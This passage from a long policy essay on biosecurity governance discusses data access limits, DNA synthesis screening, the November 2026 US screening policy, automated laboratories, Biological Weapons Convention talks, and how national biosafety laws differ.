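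Another objection is that much of the data is already public. The proposal covers only newly created data, so existing archives would stay open. Pannu told Axios that even if developers leave sensitive data out of a model, others can train the model on what remains online. She does not want to keep legitimate researchers out, but objects to posting such data "anonymously on the internet where no one can track who downloads it".

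How much this objection matters depends on how fast the data are growing. If a kind of data doubles every two years, today's public archive will be half of the total in two years and a quarter in four, so controls on new data could soon matter a great deal. But such controls will matter little if an existing archive already contains what a model needs. This may be true of ordinary virus sequences, since several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. Detailed measurements of mutations' effects cost more to produce, so the case for controlling them is stronger, unless models can learn the same things from sequences.

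Controls on data could also make it easier to release models openly. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers would have less reason to withhold a model if the data needed to make it dangerous were hard to get. Scientists who value open models therefore have a reason to accept limits on data, provided they stay narrow.

### Screening by resemblance and by function

A dangerous design can do no physical harm until somebody makes it, which for many projects means ordering DNA. In synthesis screening, the DNA supplier checks what was ordered and who ordered it. Gammack, the head of one supplier, describes the process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier compares the order with sequences linked to pathogens, toxins and other risks. If something matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make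 the DNA.

Most screening systems look for resemblance to known threats, so they may miss a protein that does the same job with a quite different sequence. Function-based screening would instead assess sequences by what they are likely to do. ProGen's enzymes, which were harmless, showed that proteins with quite different sequences can do the same job.

In October 2025, a study in *Science* found that some protein sequences that AI had redesigned could get past screening software in computer-based tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers had found a gap in the software, but they had not shown that any of the designs would be dangerous. It is encouraging that screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the study appeared, but suppliers will have to keep updating their software as design tools improve.

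Broader screening produces more false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a supplier receives 100,000 orders, ten of them dangerous, and its software catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would have to examine about 1,009 orders. If a function-based system caught all ten but wrongly flagged 3% of the rest, they would have to examine about 3,010. Catching the tenth dangerous order could easily be worth the extra work, but a supplier competing on price may not want to pay for it. Suppliers check customers as well as sequences because a flagged order from a known vaccine laboratory takes less time to clear.

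### A deadline in October

US officials had planned to move gradually towards screening sequences by function. The health department's 2023 guidance recommended that screening start with regulated organisms and toxins, then expand to every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity as information and methods improved (Federal Register, 2023). In 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) made screening a condition of federal funding (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a group of agencies was to assess the science before a wider definition of dangerous sequences took effect on 13 October 2026.

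The executive order of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace the framework. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the path forward after the order as uncertain. Eleven days before the October date, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, complained that suppliers still lacked the promised guidance on recognising a sequence by its function. Unlike most adaptive rules, the framework had both a scheduled change and a group to assess the evidence, but suppliers did not get the instructions they needed in time.

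The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the policy's main requirements. Anyone who receives federal life-science money may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

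NIST will also maintain a list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them. This resembles the hybrid between broad capability criteria and definite lists, in that experts decide what is dangerous and suppliers apply the result. NIST can improve the algorithm without asking each company to judge function for itself. NIST will try to get test orders past suppliers, whereas the old framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

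Benchtop machines need separate treatment because they make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. Under the new policy, a machine must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall points out that the rule covers only new machines. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper's account of a report in *Science*.

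In the same article, Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work in so little time. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". This is a serious weakness, since the whole system depends on NIST to test the software and keep the algorithm current. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also thinks the policy will make misuse harder. However, he finds some of its wording vague and expects the policy to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers.

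### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

The November policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Many suppliers may screen every order because they serve both federally and privately funded customers, but a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to. Gammack explains that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning down a sale, so a company that skips it may win the business.

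Two bills would extend screening to the whole US market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, in January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and would set up a "governance sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Congress had passed neither this bill nor the House's, H.R. 10197, by mid-November. NTI wants legislators to combine the two early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, and to require a review of the rules every two years.

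The proposal has unusually wide support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and leaders of US companies that make DNA. AI companies would also benefit from a strong check that somebody else operates, and established DNA suppliers would benefit from a rule that raises their cheaper rivals' costs. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* presents this commercial advantage as an argument for the law. The advantage is a good reason to let NIST, rather than the largest suppliers, decide what counts as adequate screening, though it is not an argument against the law.

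California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements within the state. Gammack welcomes it but would prefer a national law, because differing state rules would be hard to administer.

The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would create legal duties to screen. The European Parliament and the member states would have to approve it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also discusses an initiative in New Zealand and suggests that US rules could spread screening to other countries without a treaty. A foreign supplier selling to American universities would have to meet the US standard and might find it simpler to screen all its orders. US rules would have less influence on suppliers that sell only in their home markets.

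### Laboratories for hire

Screening may also become less dependable as technology changes. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) concede this in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, although they work for Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds DNA screening. They still want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, but Sentinel Bio is also beginning to fund work on the security of automated laboratories and companies that do experiments for hire.

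Some of these laboratories can already do a lot with little human direction. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which still needed people to keep it running. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients for making a standard protein. Over six rounds of experiments, the cost of the ingredients fell by about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram of protein.

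A harmless project like this would not by itself earn a laboratory a low rating under Smith and colleagues' Automated Laboratory Security Tiers, which classify laboratories by what an intruder could produce in them. That criterion is sensible for a laboratory that takes instructions over the internet, because its work can change completely from one customer to the next without anyone moving a machine.

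General-purpose equipment can make many things. If assessors considered everything a skilled intruder might do with a laboratory's robots, most laboratories could end up in the top tier, and assessors could no longer use the tiers to identify which ones needed the most protection. They could avoid this by counting only what a laboratory could make with the materials, cell types and containment it has. A company could then move to a lower tier by removing equipment it did not need, or by requiring staff to load certain materials by hand.

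## International application

A laboratory that takes instructions over the internet can serve customers in many countries, and a virus that escapes from it can spread to all of them. One government's rules therefore give only partial protection. Governments have tried to extend that protection through a treaty, voluntary guidance and national laws, but there is no world legislature to set a capability threshold or revise it when the evidence changes.

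### A ban on purposes

The main international law is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Under Article I, its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion.

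Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention lists no specific organisms and applies to agents and toxins whatever their origin or method of production. It therefore covers a toxin designed with an AI model in 2026 as fully as it covered anthrax in 1972. The US policy written forty years later covered only 15 listed agents and toxins.

The criterion goes beyond lists, but it is not quite a capability rule, because it depends on purpose. A government can legally keep a few vials of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to start a weapons programme, although it could do the same things with them in either case. Quantity gives some evidence of purpose, since testing a vaccine does not require a tonne of anthrax. But a small stock proves little, because a government that can grow bacteria quickly has little need of a large one.

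This breadth has kept the ban from going out of date, but it also makes violations hard to prove, because an inspector has to infer purpose from the surrounding evidence.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 deals with this problem by combining a similar ban based on purpose with lists of chemicals that members must declare and inspectors can check. Chemicals not on the lists are still illegal as weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has neither lists nor inspectors. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (Zhang, 2026) reports that anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's role until 1992. Members can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

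### Four years of talks

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a binding verification protocol in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 they created a working group to strengthen the treaty in seven areas, including compliance and scientific review. The group works by consensus and is supposed to report to a review conference in 2027.

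Progress has been slow. The December 2025 session ended without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025), and CBW Events (2026) describes "modest progress" on the last day of an extra session in February. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings since 2006, publishes as CBW Events.

Even if adopted, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which delegates have since revised, would only set up another working group to develop a verification system. That group would consider laboratory visits, mandatory declarations and quick investigations of suspected violations. Unless members called a special conference, it would report to the review conference due in 2032, 31 years after the previous attempt to create a verification system failed.

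The plan for scientific advice is further along. Members currently consider new science mainly at their review conferences, held about every five years. Under the October 2025 draft, each member could nominate one expert to a review group, and a smaller committee of up to 25 would build on the group's findings. Temporary groups could study narrow technical questions. In August 2026, delegates agreed that the review group would report every year, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

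The draft would have the review group adopt its findings by consensus but also include minority views, which is close to the plural advice Andy Stirling recommends. The experts could only advise, and members would choose their broad themes by consensus. The October draft would also end the experts' mandate at the next review conference unless members renewed it, so a deadlock there would abolish the body that warns of new dangers.

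### What 93.5% agreement means

By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft's text. The talks are further from success than that figure suggests, because every agreement is provisional until members accept the whole report. On the first day of the session, some delegations declined to confirm paragraphs they had accepted informally.

The unresolved text also covers decision-making power, such as which future decisions will need consensus and how much the annual meeting of members can decide. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two countries that have raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned wording about legally binding verification, and it alone did not accept a compromise on how geography should factor into choosing scientific experts.

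Delegates have struggled to agree even on voluntary guidance. Chinese and American universities helped to write the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a model for scientists' codes of conduct. The October draft would have had members "welcome" the guidelines. In August the United States proposed deleting the reference, Iran preferred to "take note" of them, and China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

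Consensus gives every member a veto, so each added member lowers the chance of agreement, as with the three reviewers who each had to approve a project. If 100 delegations each had a 99% chance of accepting a text and decided independently, all of them would accept it only about 37% of the time. In practice, delegations bargain and put pressure on one another, which makes agreement more likely, but a single determined government can still block the text.

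The UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the group's last session for 7 to 11 December 2026. Italy's ambassador, who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". Guthrie reports that some individual delegates have begun to wonder about moving the work to another forum. He suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol could support investigations of suspected attacks, but it has no equivalent of the Convention's promises of scientific cooperation, which many developing countries value.

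The Convention may still have done much good without inspectors. Guthrie credits it with a major part in preventing biological weapons from becoming widespread. This is plausible, since a clear ban makes it harder for a government to defend such a programme even to its own officials. But it is hard to separate the treaty's effect from other reasons for restraint, such as the difficulty of controlling a disease once it spreads.

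### Guidance without legal force

WHO's 2022 framework for the responsible use of the life sciences is voluntary, which avoids the need for international consensus. It starts from values such as safety, integrity, fairness and justice between generations, and divides responsibility among governments, research institutions, funders, publishers, companies and scientists. Each country is supposed to adapt the guidance to its own laws and risks. A country with one high-containment laboratory might need a few trained inspectors, while a country with hundreds of biotechnology companies might need a licensing agency.

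Zhang, a health researcher in Sydney, rates the framework as highly suitable for poorer countries because WHO designed it to be adapted, but notes that it has no means of enforcement. This is a personal judgement, and evidence of uptake is thin. Zhang found examples of national oversight in the United States, Denmark and Uganda, but their scope and legal authority vary greatly. These examples do not show that the framework changed anything, and US oversight is much older than the framework. Nobody appears to have published a count of the countries that have implemented it.

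Zhang draws on WHO's framework to propose an order in which a country could build its own system. In the first year, the country would establish legal authority, review by research institutions, and disease surveillance. Over the next two years, it would improve laboratory management and emergency plans. It would then add protection against cyberattacks on laboratories and safeguards for publishing sensitive results. This order is sensible for a country starting from nothing, because a ministry cannot enforce publication rules without legal authority. But the plan leaves digital risks until the fourth year, by which time several generations of AI models will have appeared. Zhang calls the timings illustrative, and a country could introduce a few simple digital measures earlier.

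*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) came out of a conference in April 2026 with more than 100 experts from universities, governments, civil society and the AI industry, and was published that June. The conference's secretariat adopted the seven principles based on the discussions, so they have no legal force, and a reader cannot tell how many of the experts supported each one. The entreaties from the 2025 summit, by contrast, had to meet a minimum number of endorsements.

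Under the principles, AI developers should assess new capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as risks increase. Governance should include the whole world, and the secretariat expects to refine the principles with experience. Capability-based, adaptive and pluralistic governance is mostly presented as an aim. The most definite principle is that no AI system may initiate or authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A government could check whether its armed forces comply. The biological provisions set no equally clear limit, perhaps because a model that helps with biology has far more legitimate uses than one that can launch a missile.

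### Few specialists, many duties

Many countries lack the people needed for continuous evaluation. In *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*, Masisi, Atsama Amougou and colleagues (2026) examined policies from the main African biosafety bodies and several national governments. They describe few trained inspectors, uneven laboratory accreditation, agencies with overlapping or separate mandates, and dependence on digital platforms run by foreign companies.

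The bodies that Masisi and colleagues examined mostly oversee physical things. The certification programmes of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) cover containment and laboratory safety, and have no level for auditors of biological design software. The African Union Development Agency's AI roadmap contains no guidance on screening DNA sequences. National AI strategies in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Ethiopia concentrate on topics such as economic growth and ethical use, and do not address AI that designs biological molecules. Their review relied on published documents, so it is better evidence of gaps in official policy than of what officials do in practice.

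A ministry responsible for biosafety might have little time left for AI. For example, a hypothetical ministry with six biosafety officers, each working 44 weeks a year, has 264 working weeks available. If it inspects 60 laboratories a year, and each inspection and its report take one officer four weeks, inspections use 240 of those weeks. The remaining 24 weeks, about half of one officer's working year, are far too few for a laboratory trial like the one that tested chatbots with beginners.

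Masisi and colleagues therefore recommend adding AI to existing biosafety and research reviews instead of creating new regulators. They also recommend training key staff and setting basic expectations for DNA screening. For instance, a university committee could add questions to its existing form about whether an AI tool designed any of the sequences and whether anyone had checked what those sequences might do. This would cost very little, but it would work only if the committee understood the answers, and it would not reach people who never submit a form.

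A small country could also rely on tests run by others. An African centre could evaluate important models once and share the results with every government on the continent, or governments could accept results from a European or American institute. Either approach would be a much better use of scarce specialists than 50 separate evaluations. But the institute that runs the tests also chooses what to test. An institute in London might concentrate on human pandemics and ignore a cattle disease that could ruin farmers in Botswana.

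Delegates in Geneva raised a similar concern when they disagreed over how to choose the treaty's scientific experts. According to an automatic, unofficial transcript published by the United Nations, Uganda's delegate said that the country has many outbreaks and that it would be shocking if experts discussed them without Ugandan representation. Countries that cannot run their own tests should at least have a say in which tests the experts run.

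Taking part in the talks also requires staff. The August session split into small groups, five of which met in parallel on one day, but many delegations had only one person available for most of the time. Even Australia said it could not attend them all. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) suggests that outside organisations could help under-resourced delegations. Sponsors paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend in August, which helped, but each expert could attend only one meeting at a time. Dividing authority among more bodies can therefore reduce the influence of small countries unless somebody also pays for their participation.

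### Access as an old grievance

Limits on access to biological models and data revive a dispute as old as the Biological Weapons Convention. Article III forbids members to help anyone make biological weapons, while Article X gives them a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries cite the danger of weapons when they refuse a sale, and importing countries reply that the refusals hold back their medicine and industry.

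Both sides can cite previous review conferences, which declared that members should not use Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes but also called for effective export controls. Delegates at the August session agreed on a paragraph about restrictions only after rewriting it to recall these earlier understandings, which leaves the dispute largely unresolved.

Capability-based rules could make this grievance worse. Under a purely purpose-based rule, a laboratory in Kampala that wants a model for vaccine research has the same claim as one in Boston. Under a capability-based rule, the supplier considers what the laboratory could do with the model and whether it has adequate safeguards, and the laboratory in Kampala may not qualify because it cannot afford them. Each decision might be reasonable, but together they would leave scientists in poor countries with worse tools for studying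 the diseases around them. Those scientists would then publish less, attract less funding and find it even harder to qualify.

This is a strong objection to limiting access without offering help, but a weaker one to limiting access at all, because an outbreak from a badly protected laboratory would probably hurt its own region first. Berke and colleagues suggest that governments should pair restrictions on dangerous capabilities with efforts to reduce the incentives to acquire them. A supplier could also let scientists run a model remotely on the supplier's secure computers, explain any refusal in writing, and state which safeguards would reverse it.

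Those safeguards would need funding. The October draft proposes a fund for cooperation under the Convention, but contributions would be voluntary. Recipients would also be asked to contribute, with a guideline of 5% of a project's cost for the least developed countries and small island states and 10% for others. In August delegates could not agree on who could donate. The United States objected to wording that would allow donations from outside the treaty's membership, such as from the European Union, while the Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute unless the EU could.

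### Different laws for similar laboratories

National laws differ in what they count as dangerous and whom they cover.

| Rule | What brings work under it | Who must comply | A notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act | Handling a listed toxin, or a pathogen in a regulated risk group | Public and private laboratories | AI models and data without a physical agent |
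| China's Biosecurity Law | Biotechnology research that officials class as high, medium or low risk, among other activities | Public and private organisations | Much depends on how ministries define the classes |
| EU Dual-Use Regulation | Exporting controlled items | Exporters | Little oversight of research inside the EU |
| US policy of July 2026 | Seven experimental outcomes with serious consequences | Recipients of federal money | Most privately funded research |

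Canada's 2009 law sorts pathogens into risk groups according to the danger they pose to individuals and the public. Working with a pathogen in a regulated group requires a licence, even if no schedule names that pathogen. People who handle the most sensitive agents also need security clearance. The law can therefore cover pathogens that a closed list would miss, and unlike the US policy, it applies regardless of who funds the work.

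China's law, in force since April 2021, is much broader, covering outbreaks, laboratory safety, drug resistance, invasive species and biological weapons. Ministries publish and adjust the standards and lists for classifying research, so the law has the same basic structure as the hybrid in which experts turn broad criteria into specific lists. Only organisations legally established in China may conduct high- or medium-risk research. The law also treats human genetic material as a national resource and restricts foreign access to it, so wealthy Western countries are not alone in limiting what they share.

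Canada built its law mainly around public health and safety, while China treated biology as part of a wider idea of national security. Governments with the same scientific evidence can regulate different things because they worry about different losses. They may also accept different amounts of risk. Some require proof of safety before allowing a new technology, as many European governments have with genetically modified crops, and others wait for evidence of harm.

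Some of this variation is reasonable. Suppose an experiment on bird flu has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outbreak that would do $5 billion of damage worldwide, so the expected loss is $5 million. A country with infected farms expects $8 million in benefits from the results, and a country without bird flu expects $2 million. The first country has a case for approving the experiment and the second should refuse, even though they agree on every fact.

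But suppose the country without bird flu would suffer only a tenth of the worldwide damage. If it counts only its own losses, the expected loss falls to $500,000 and it will approve the experiment. Its rule would then be looser because foreigners bear most of the risk. Other countries have good reason to object to that, and much less reason to object to rules that differ because a country has different needs.

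### A common minimum

Common minimum rules are most valuable where harm can cross borders. They might require every country to license work that could start a pandemic, screen DNA orders, and tell other governments when it refuses a dangerous project. This would make it harder to take a project to a country with a more lenient regulator. Countries could still choose their own committees, training and penalties.

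Governments would need a way to keep even a short set of common rules up to date. If they wrote a detailed list of dangerous capabilities into a treaty that changes only by consensus, a single country could block the correction of a mistake for years. A better treaty would keep its ban broad and let a technical body revise the tests and lists, perhaps by a large majority vote. The countries most worried about losing their veto would probably oppose this.

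Allowing variation also helps governments learn, but only if they can compare results. Members of the Convention are supposed to exchange yearly reports on subjects such as their high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks. Many reports are missing or incomplete, and the October draft would encourage countries that struggle with them to submit what they can. Partial reports are better than none, but a government could also use this concession to hide a problem. Screening is easier to compare because the same harmless test orders could go to suppliers in several countries.

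Countries can start testing verification measures before there is a final agreement. The October draft encourages them to do this voluntarily with their own industries and submit the findings. For example, two or three governments could inspect one another's vaccine plants and report how often inspectors could distinguish a peaceful purpose from a hidden one, and how many commercial secrets the companies had to reveal.
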